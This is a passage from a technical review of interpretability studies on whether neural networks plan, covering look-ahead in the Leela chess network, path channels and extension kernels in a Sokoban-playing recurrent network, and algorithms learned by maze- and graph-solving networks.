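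The head L12H12 also appears in the longer lines. It responds to sequences in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move lands somewhere else. The knight puzzle has this form. Cruz found that the head carries information back in much the same way whether the sequence occupies moves one to three or moves three to five. That is hard to explain if Leela has memorised each tactic separately, because there would then be no reason for similar tactics two moves apart to share a mechanism.

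But the mechanism also varies by type of position. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. Some kinds of puzzle don't depend strongly on any single head. Leela seems to reuse the same mechanisms across time but use different ones for different tactics. This places it in the middle of the range, about where Jenner placed it.

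To look for search, Cruz needed positions where Leela gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and confidently predicted how each line would continue. The moves that mattered also had to land on different squares. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, only around 600 qualified. Cruz then patched the square where the third move of one line would land, and this often raised the probability of the first move of the *other* line.

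Leela's probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of one move raises the probability of other moves. The result therefore shows that Leela represents two lines, that the score of each first move depends on what would come later in its line, and that the output favours the higher score. This is search in a minimal sense, much less than the engine's search, which uses what it has found in one line to decide which to examine next. In these puzzles, L12H12 appeared to handle the two lines separately. The sample is small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group, and Cruz accepts that the study can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

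*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also gives some evidence of search, in a newer and stronger Leela network called BT4. The study broke BT4's activations down into simpler features and traced which of them contributed to each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, which Lin and colleagues connect to the way the network scores each move from the squares it starts and ends on. A network that relied only on heuristics could have parallel pathways for the same reason, so this is weaker evidence of search than Cruz's patching.

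### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

Jenner et al. and Cruz mainly studied puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann et al. studied what happens inside the network when it gets a puzzle wrong. They used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. To read the choice after layer 9, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the normal output stage.

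The early choices are those of a weak player, and the rating climbs steeply near the end. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, which Sandmann and colleagues number from zero, the ratings included these:

| Last layer used | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 (next to last) | 1670 |
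| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

One of their examples closely resembles the knight puzzle. The solution is to sacrifice a knight with check on g3, where a pawn captures it and mate follows on h6. The earliest readings favour queen moves and then captures. The network ranks checks highest by layer 9 and a quiet rook move highest at layer 12. Only at the end does the knight sacrifice rank first, replacing the moves suggested by rules of thumb.

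In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer has the solution but the final output does not. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave more than 50% probability to each of the winning player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so the network could clearly finish the solution despite missing the first move. The winning line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of forgotten puzzles, and about half of those mates took only two of the player's own moves.

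Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on these positions to test whether look-ahead had failed in them. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the same single number in L12H12 again cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the third move's landing square up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in the puzzles the network solved. The pattern was the same as in solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller, as expected when the right move starts with a lower probability.

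That doesn't prove that look-ahead found the solution in every forgotten puzzle. The right move was a check in 76.9% of them and a capture in 77.9%, and the earlier layers favor checks and captures anyway, so some solutions may have ranked first only for that reason. Sandmann and colleagues partly tested this on puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move ranked first at the next-to-last layer. When they cut the single connection in L12H12, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In those cases, at least, its rank depended on information about future moves. In the rest, look-ahead may have used other routes, or a heuristic may have been enough.

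### A preference for safe play

The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The network still solved 63.4% of the puzzles just before the last feed-forward step, so most of the switching happened at the very end. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves, which would usually be sensible because most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes.

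To measure it, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older version of the Stockfish engine, that score features of a position such as the safety of the player's king. For each legal move they calculated how much the score would change, then averaged the changes using the probabilities that a given layer assigned to the moves:

Δc = Σ P(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)].

If c measures the safety of one's own king, a high Δc means the layer favours moves that protect the king. The early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while the late layers shifted towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

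They then steered the network the other way, changing the activations at layer 13 so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random changes of the same kind did much less.

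The 71.7% needs careful interpretation because most of these puzzles reward aggression, so any push towards aggressive moves will solve some of them, whether or not the network had already found the answer. In the general set, the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The gap suggests that steering does recover existing solutions, but the 34.4% shows that it also produces right answers when there was no earlier solution to recover. The experiment is strong evidence that a preference for safety helps cause the errors, but weaker evidence that look-ahead had solved all the forgotten puzzles that steering solved.

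Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training target was also at fault by running the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle, to see if it preferred the safe moves too. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so the network would have learned to play the sacrifice if these positions had occurred in training. It probably learned a rule that works in ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where the rule fails. The full engine does find the solutions with enough search, but it needs more visits than it would with the policy from the next-to-last layer, because a low P(a) delays the visits that would prove the move good.

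The last layer still improves the network's play overall. The full network is rated about 600 points higher than the version that stops one layer earlier, and the last layer also helps the engine on puzzles that the network solves.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar error in BT4, which also put too much weight on defence. White could checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. They traced the error to features for defending White's g2 pawn, which no longer matters once the game is over. This is a single case study, but it involves a different network and method.

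### What a wrong move can prove

Leela can look two moves ahead in many of the forgotten puzzles, although its moves alone would suggest that it can't. A network can give a bad answer because it never worked out the consequences, or because it did and something else outweighed them. This weakens p.b.'s argument from the composed problems, and it also applies to the failures that Mészáros and colleagues found on unusual chess positions, because both tests recorded only the final output.

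We can say that a network planned but was overruled when it failed only if we have evidence from inside the network, like the evidence Sandmann and colleagues collected. Without that, repeated failure is still some reason to doubt that a network plans.

Look-ahead and heuristics can also compete within one forward pass. Leela's network represents a rook on a square it hasn't reached and uses that to raise the score of a knight sacrifice, while a general bias against sacrifices pushes the score down. In terms of Bush and colleagues' conditions, the plan still influences the output in a forgotten puzzle, since cutting the connection from the future move lowers the probability of the correct move, but the influence is too weak to decide which move the network picks.

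Leela's look-ahead appears to rely on chess-specific knowledge. The heads that seem to trace consequences follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks, and Leela's designers built some of this knowledge into the input, which lists the squares that some type of piece could reach from each square in one move. Jenner expected any search inside Leela to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and thought it unlikely that the network contains a search that could be given a different goal. These studies are therefore evidence of planning in chess, and give no reason to expect that Leela could plan in another domain.

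## How a Sokoban network builds its plans

The best-studied Sokoban network learned from rewards alone, unlike Leela, which learned from the results of a search program. Researchers have traced the Sokoban network's planning down to particular weights.

### Pushes that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto target squares and can't pull them. Walking into a box moves it one square ahead if that square is free, so the player can't push two at once. In the level below, P is the player, B is the box, T is the target and # is a wall. Walls also surround the board, and the squares are named as in chess.

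```
    a  b  c  d
4   .  P  .  .
3   .  B  .  #
2   .  .  #  .
1   .  .  .  T
```

A rule of thumb that pushes the box closer to the target can lose this level. The box on b3 is two columns and two rows from the target on d1, so pushing it right or down shortens the distance from four squares to three. Pushing it right puts it on c3, with walls to its right and below it. The player can't push the box into those walls or stand on them to push it left or up, so the box stays there and the level is lost.

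The rule "never push a box against a wall" also fails, because the solution is to push the box down twice to b1, walk round to a1 and push it right twice. The box can never leave the bottom row after it reaches b1, and this does no harm only because the target is in that row. Whether a push is safe depends on what has to happen several pushes later, and in levels with more boxes, one box can also block the way to another.

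### A network with no built-in search

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The usual version has three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, which form a stack of 32 maps of the level, known as channels. The layers are convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every square and mostly combine information from neighbouring squares. They are also recurrent, so the maps carry over from one move to the next. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

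Nothing in this design resembles a search procedure, and the training was model-free. In the version that later researchers studied most closely, the network gains 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Each of its 900,000 training levels had four boxes on a 10-by-10 board with walls along the edge.

Guez and colleagues' network, the DRC, solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. Other networks with a built-in planning procedure solved between 56% and 84%. But a large network with neither a planning procedure nor a memory solved 96%, so a high solve rate is weak evidence of planning. The DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of four.

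The network also improved when it had more time, which is better evidence of planning because a learned shortcut would not benefit from extra computation. Guez and colleagues made the DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so it processed the same board repeatedly, and it then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

### Pacing in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found much the same. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the network's solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the network without that time pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

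The network also takes extra time without being forced to. It sometimes walks in a circle, touches no box and ends up where it started, although every step costs it 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles in medium levels. They argue that training encouraged the habit because it gives the network time to finish a plan before it makes a push it can't take back, and they have several pieces of evidence:

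- Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level.
- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When they retrained the network with an option to stand still that cost less than moving, standing still replaced much of the pacing.
- A probe's predictions of where the boxes would go improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 points at the same stage of other levels.

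The last result has a wide spread, and the researchers accept that some cycles are accidents. Still, the combined evidence that the network paces to gain computing time is strong. What the network computes is less clear from behaviour alone. The amount of thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. Giving the network more than 16 thinking steps also slightly lowered its solve rate, whereas an ordinary search program wouldn't get worse with more time.

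Bush and colleagues linked thinking time to how far ahead a level requires the player to look. They made levels with a box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. When the corridor was two squares long, their DRC solved at least half of the levels with no extra time. For corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three thinking steps to do the same. A process that works back from the far end would take longer for a longer corridor, while a stored rule against blocking corridors shouldn't.

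### Reading a plan off the board

To see what the network computes in that time, Bush and colleagues trained two probes. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe can also predict that this will never happen.

Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a given square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely improved these probes, but it greatly improved the much weaker comparison probes on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store what will happen on a square at that square's position in the maps.

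Bush and colleagues drew the box probe's predictions as arrows on the board, which form routes from boxes to targets. The routes take shape over the first few steps, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one level, the network at first planned to push a box down a short corridor. This would have cut the player off from another box, and within a few rounds of computation the network replaced the route with a longer one. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target. One of them could reach no other target, and the network rerouted the other box to a different target.

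Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. When they blocked a planned route, the network found a way round in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three examples and kept its old route in two. They suspect that the network sometimes treats a route as finished and stops searching for alternatives. The examples were made by hand, so the counts are not success rates, but a network that had merely stored routes in training would not be expected to replace one when a wall blocked it.

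### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affect play or are only a by-product. They used 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 where one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the direction of travel to the activations at the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size using probes with random weights.

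| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. Without thinking time, the network could not solve any of another 200 levels with corridors. Writing in part of the correct plan often had the same effect as extra time.

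Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on standard levels of the hardest grade. Editing a box's direction changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were edits that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. The network may reject pushes with bad consequences, or the edits may have failed because they changed only one square at a time and contradicted the old plan still held in the activations for other squares. Once the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

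### From activations to weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a DRC and found that the plan could be read from them without a probe. For example, a strong activation on a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed down. They call 59 of the channels path channels because they hold the routes of the boxes, the player or both. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover moves 10 to 50. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

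The network extends these paths with kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how the values around a square affect its next value. Write D for the "box down" channel and R for the "box right" channel. If we leave out the gates that limit each value, the update of D at a square s comes to roughly

new D(s) = D(s) + f·D(above s) + b·D(below s) + t·R(left of s) − c·R(s) − stop(s),

where f, b, t and c are positive numbers. Each term has a job:

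- The f term extends a path forwards. A box that gets pushed down from the square above lands on s, so the next push down would start from s.
- The b term extends a path backwards. Before a box can go down from the square below s, it has to get there, and a push down from s would do that.
- The t term lets a path turn, since a box can arrive from the left and then go down. It is smaller than f and b, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.
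- The c term makes directions compete, because a box on s can't go down and right at the same time.
- The stop term puts negative values on obstacles, and it also keeps paths from running on past a target.

The f and b terms carry negative values as well as positive ones, so the same kernels that build paths also prune them. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and erases it, so another route can replace it.

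### The small level, round by round

The level at the start of this section is small enough to work through by hand. A box on b3 could go down or right, so both channels start active there. A box could arrive on the target at d1 through a push right from c1 or a push down from d2, so those squares start active too. The table lists the squares where each channel is active after each round. (The real network is less tidy, and because it has several layers it can extend a path by several squares per move.)

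| Round | Box down | Box right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b3, d2 | b3, c1 |
| 1 | b3, b2, d2 | b3, c3, b1, c1 |
| 2 | b3, b2 | b3, c3, b1, c1 |
| 3 | b3, b2 | b3, b1, c1 |
| 4 | b3, b2 | b1, c1 |

In round 1, three of the paths grow by one square. The fourth, working back from d2, runs into the wall on d3. In round 2, the negative value on d3 erases d2. Meanwhile, the downward path from the box joins the path back from the target, since a push down from b2 puts the box on b1, where "right" is already active. The turning kernel strengthens this connection. The path to the right of the box now runs into d3 as well, and the negative value erases c3 in round 3 and reaches b3 in round 4. There, a complete route supports "down", which suppresses what is left of "right".

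The remaining plan is to push the box down from b3 and b2, then right from b1 and c1, which solves the puzzle. The network has avoided the trap on c3 because the route through it was a dead end.

Other channels turn this into a route for the player. They copy each push, shifted to the square where the player has to stand, and use their own extension kernels to fill in the walks between pushes. A last set of channels picks the next move.

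### Testing the parts

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one within a couple of moves. When they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. In a larger level where the network first follows a dead end, they made the negative values at the wall positive. The network then kept the dead-end path and planned a route straight through the wall.

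They then repeated that edit in 512 levels, wherever a path had faded next to a negative value. The edit kept the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values that serve other purposes in the short-term channels, such as settling the competition between directions. This is plausible, but they did not separate out those cases.

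They also tested whether the path channels matter for play as a whole. At each step, they erased the values a group of channels carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, since doing it to a random 37 path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

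Finally, they edited channels directly in 10,000 situations, trying to make the network take a different action from the one it had chosen.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next move | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Box route, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Player route, through a probe | 20.7% |

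The figures near 100% reveal little about planning, because those channels are the last stage before the output. The box-channel result is more informative. The player channels score lower because they affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where the player was pushing one. The probes do worse because they also rely on channels that only correlate with the plan.

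These findings come from one trained network. To see if it was typical, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most clearly showed the competition between directions. All five networks share the same design and game, so other designs may learn to play differently. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but they did not trace its weights.

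### Longer paths under the same rules

The last stage of a DRC accepts only boards of the size it trained on. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with a small probe that reads the next move from the activations. The rest of the network uses the same weights on every square, so the modified network could run on larger boards without further training. It solved 64 of 484 collected levels that were larger than ten squares in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that fitted within the original size. It failed on long zig-zag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16, however much thinking time it had.

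The later study traced the failure to activations that fade as a path grows, which had not mattered on ten-by-ten boards because they never required very long paths. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the paths by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed. (The study's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.) Increasing a few weights by a fifth would not make a table of memorised small boards solve large ones. The network has learned a procedure that works over distances that never came up in training, and the researchers understood it well enough to repair it.

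But the larger boards still follow Sokoban's rules. The forward kernel shifts a path by one square because a push moves a box by one square. If boxes instead slid until they hit something, as on ice, the kernels would still extend paths one square at a time and turn corners in the middle of the floor, where no box could stop. A classical planner could handle this version once someone changed its domain file. The DRC has no separate set of rules to replace, because the same weights describe a push and carry out the search.

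The network's search method also suits Sokoban. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a path from either end, but many problems have no such landmarks. Bush and colleagues call the algorithm domain-specific, and Guez and colleagues had already described it as "tailored to the domain".

Guez and colleagues also got good results from the same design in other games, including a maze with ghosts and a puzzle with keys and locked boxes, and Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in the maze game. But each game had its own network, trained from scratch. The results therefore suggest that this kind of training can produce planning in more than one domain, but not that a network trained on Sokoban could plan in any of the other games. None of these studies tested that, and little in the weights suggests it would work.

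### How the network judges a whole plan

Two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning are now well supported in Sokoban. The network forms plans, and the plans guide its moves. There is also good evidence that it meets the third condition, evaluation, in a limited way, because it drops routes that run into walls and competing routes suppress each other. This is also a modest form of search, since the network generates more than one route and keeps the one with more support.

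No one has found a place where the network scores a complete plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and failed to find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and picking the most valuable. After tracing the weights, they partly revised that view and argued that the strength of a path works somewhat like an estimate of value. In the slides for a talk on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim only that they can identify "sort of a value function".

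One experiment shows how rough that estimate is. The researchers gave the network a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and set its activations so that both routes were already complete except for the last two squares. The network chose the longer one, which happened to arrive with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore seems to choose whichever route connects first. That is normally the shortest route, because paths grow at a steady rate, but the network doesn't appear to penalise length directly, even though it was penalised for every step in training.

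Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a proven case of what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, an optimiser produced by training. The network does search for routes that connect boxes to targets, and its kernels encode a preference for such routes. Whether this makes it a mesa-optimiser depends on how explicit the objective has to be. If an optimiser must represent an objective and score whole plans against it, the evidence is not enough to show that the network qualifies.

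Other parts of the network's play are also unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first to save steps, and the path channels don't account for when it switches. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square can, for no apparent reason, change which plan it picks. How the network connects a single box to a target doesn't explain how it detects that this box would block the player from a corridor. Edits by Bush and colleagues suggest that it detects such conflicts around its second and third layers, but the researchers did not identify the weights responsible.

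## Path-finding in mazes and graphs

Researchers had to work out the Sokoban network's method almost from scratch, but computer scientists have known several ways to solve mazes and graphs for decades, and a path-finding network may use one of them. (A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, so a maze is a graph whose nodes are squares.) Each method fails in its own way. Wall-following, for example, fails to reach a goal beside a free-standing pillar. If a trained network makes the same mistakes as one of these methods on the same mazes, that is evidence about how it works.

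Success alone is weaker evidence of planning. *HRM-Agent* (2025) describes a network that learned to reach goals in changing mazes, and infers that it can plan paths because simple heuristics would be too slow. This inference is justified only if no fast heuristic exists, and some heuristics are very good at mazes.

### A goal that researchers could move

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that walks through mazes to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

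Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time about whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the two routes part. This distance helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although an agent that compared routes would have little reason to use it.

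About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, the activations marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

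The researchers could also move the goal by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure their control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to each correct step on the path to a target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would walk a ten-step path without a mistake only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest targets. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.

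These edits change the agent's destination but don't show how it finds the way there. An agent would respond to the edit whether it planned a route to the marked square, ruled out dead ends, or followed whichever corridor pointed towards the mark, much as the taxi network followed its compass signal. Evidence of a planned route would have to come from activations that mark the squares along the way, like those that Bush and colleagues edited in Sokoban. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses newer maze agents, which look for objects such as a red cross, but it is also about which goal an agent pursues.

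### Transformers that store the maze

A planner also needs to represent where the walls are. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text listed the connected squares in random order, then gave the start, the target and the path. In their best model, probes could reconstruct the maze from the activations at a single token, the marker just before the path.

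The model's paths didn't always follow this map. In six-by-six mazes, 99.2% of its paths ended at the target, but only 84.0% obeyed the walls. In seven-by-seven mazes, which were larger than the densely connected mazes it was trained on, the figures were 98.4% and 29.7%. The model had evidently learned that a path should end at the target, even when it couldn't find a legal route. The probes also couldn't show whether the model used the map.

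Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, showed that two newer models did use their internal representation of the maze. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active only occasionally, and found features for individual connections between squares. When they switched on the feature for a connection the maze lacked, the model often took a path through the wall. Switching a feature off to close an opening worked less well.

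One of the two models could not solve mazes whose text listed more connections than it had seen in training. But when the researchers added a maze connection inside the network rather than in the text, the model used it in 35% of cases. Its solving method was therefore somewhat more general than its ability to read long lists.

These experiments are good evidence of a transition model but not of planning, since even methods that never compare routes need information about the connections.

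A network also doesn't always use a map that can be read from its internal state. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network that refines its answer to a 30-by-30 maze over repeated updates. Their probes could read properties such as whether the path was valid with roughly 90% accuracy, but deleting the directions the probes relied on did about as much damage as deleting random ones. Most of the route was in place after the first update. Replacing part of the network's internal state with state from a different maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, so this state carries the route, but the researchers could not trace it to a small set of features.

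### Bigger mazes, loops and dead ends

Some networks solve mazes far larger than any they trained on, which suggests that they have learned a general algorithm. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two such networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, which had trained only on 9 by 9 mazes. Both apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can run for more rounds on a harder maze. With 3,000 rounds, DT-Net solved all the test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99.

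Two other changes lowered the network's accuracy, each adding a feature that the training mazes lacked. Accuracy dropped steeply when the mazes contained loops, and running the network beyond 30 rounds did not help. Accuracy on nine-by-nine mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start square could have more than one way out.

DT-Net's wrong answers on looped mazes had something in common, which was that the loops were still there. Dead-end filling makes the same mistake. This method fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, leaving out the start and the goal, and repeats until no such squares remain. Take this maze, where S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

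```
    a  b  c  d  e
5   S  .  .  #  .
4   #  #  .  #  .
3   .  .  .  .  .
2   .  #  #  #  .
1   .  #  .  G  .
```

| Round | Squares filled |
|---|---|
| 1 | a1, c1, e5 |
| 2 | a2, e4 |
| 3 | a3 |
| 4 | b3 |

The squares left over are a5, b5, c5, c4, c3, d3, e3, e2, e1 and d1, which form the path. The rule checks only a square and its neighbours. It solves any loop-free maze without search, since it doesn't follow a route, compare two routes or measure a distance.

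Now suppose b1 is open. Then a1 and c1 each have two open neighbours, so the method fills e5 and then e4 and has to stop. This leaves the corridor from the start and a ring of 12 squares that includes the goal. From c3, the goal is five steps away along the right side of the ring and seven along the left. Breadth-first search would return the shorter side, while dead-end filling leaves both.

Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. DT-Net's output was identical to the algorithm's in 98.8% of them, including cases where both were wrong. The shared wrong answers are more informative than the shared correct ones, because any two correct solvers would agree on a loop-free maze. PI-Net's answers also often resembled those of dead-end filling, but with pieces of the path missing.

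DT-Net's answers fit dead-end filling, but this doesn't show that the network fills dead ends internally. The fit also fails when the start has several ways out, because dead-end filling solves mazes of this kind that DT-Net struggles with. Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has approximately learned the method, and they mention some earlier evidence that its intermediate steps match those of dead-end filling.

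A later experiment makes an exact match less likely. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) froze each pixel's activations in DT-Net as soon as the network's answer for that pixel stopped changing. In textbook dead-end filling, a filled square stays filled, so freezing it should do no harm. The normal network solved all 32 of the nine-by-nine test mazes, and the frozen one solved none. This isn't decisive either, because Knutson and colleagues had found that DT-Net's activations usually keep alternating between two states after it has solved a maze. A frozen pixel may just fall out of step with its neighbours.

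Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on data that included some looped mazes. Even a small proportion of loops greatly raised overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at larger mazes. The researchers could not match the networks' answers to any known algorithm.

To choose the correct side of a loop, a solver has to know how far each side is from the goal. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) demonstrates this with CRAM, a small learned solver that fills dead ends in loop-free mazes. On 30-by-30 mazes with loops, CRAM solved none of the 1,000 tests until its designers added a hidden layer that could store distances. With that layer and 11 more learned parameters, it solved 99.9%. In the example above, such a solver would find that d3 is four steps from the goal and b3 is six, and go right. Comparing distances is closer to planning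 than filling dead ends is, because each distance summarizes what would follow from going that way.

Networks can learn to calculate distances on graphs as well. *MINAR* (2026) identifies a small circuit in a graph network that matches the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths. Each node v repeatedly updates its distance d(v) from the starting node using its neighbours u and the lengths w of the links:

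d(v) ← min( d(v), d(u) + w(u, v) ).

But the same study found shortcut learning in a network trained on Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search together, so even training a network on the algorithms doesn't guarantee that it learns them.

### Working back from the goal in a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, looked for the algorithm inside the network instead of inferring it from mistakes. They trained a six-layer transformer on trees, graphs that branch out from a root and never rejoin. Each tree had 16 nodes, and each node had at most two branches. The model received a shuffled list of the tree's links and a goal at the tip of a branch, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

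The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer combines the two ends of each link, and each later layer can move one link up towards the root. For example, if the links are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 5→6, and the goal is 6, the second layer finds 5, the third finds 3 and the fourth finds the root, 1. The model then has the chain 1–3–5–6 and outputs 3 as the first step.

Six layers allow the model to trace five steps back from the goal. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. The swap shouldn't matter if the account is right, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

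For longer paths, the model uses two other methods. In the first, it traces parts of the tree from several nodes at once, stores them at token positions that it doesn't otherwise need, and joins parts that overlap. The second is a form of dead-end filling that looks one step ahead, in which the model favours children of the current node that have children of their own. A leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end, so this rule is always right when only one child continues, but the model has to guess when both do.

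Working backwards from the goal in a tree is look-ahead, but it involves little search, because each node has only one parent and so there are no alternative paths to compare. The Sokoban network is a better example of search because the paths it extends backwards from its targets can compete with one another.

The five-step limit applies to a single forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can find paths in trees if it writes out its steps, first tracing the path from the goal back to the root and then reversing it.

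### Learning to search larger graphs

In a graph where paths can rejoin, a solver may have to track many routes. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to name the next node on a path to a goal. They measured a problem's difficulty by its depth, the number of steps the model must look ahead to tell the right next node from the wrong ones.

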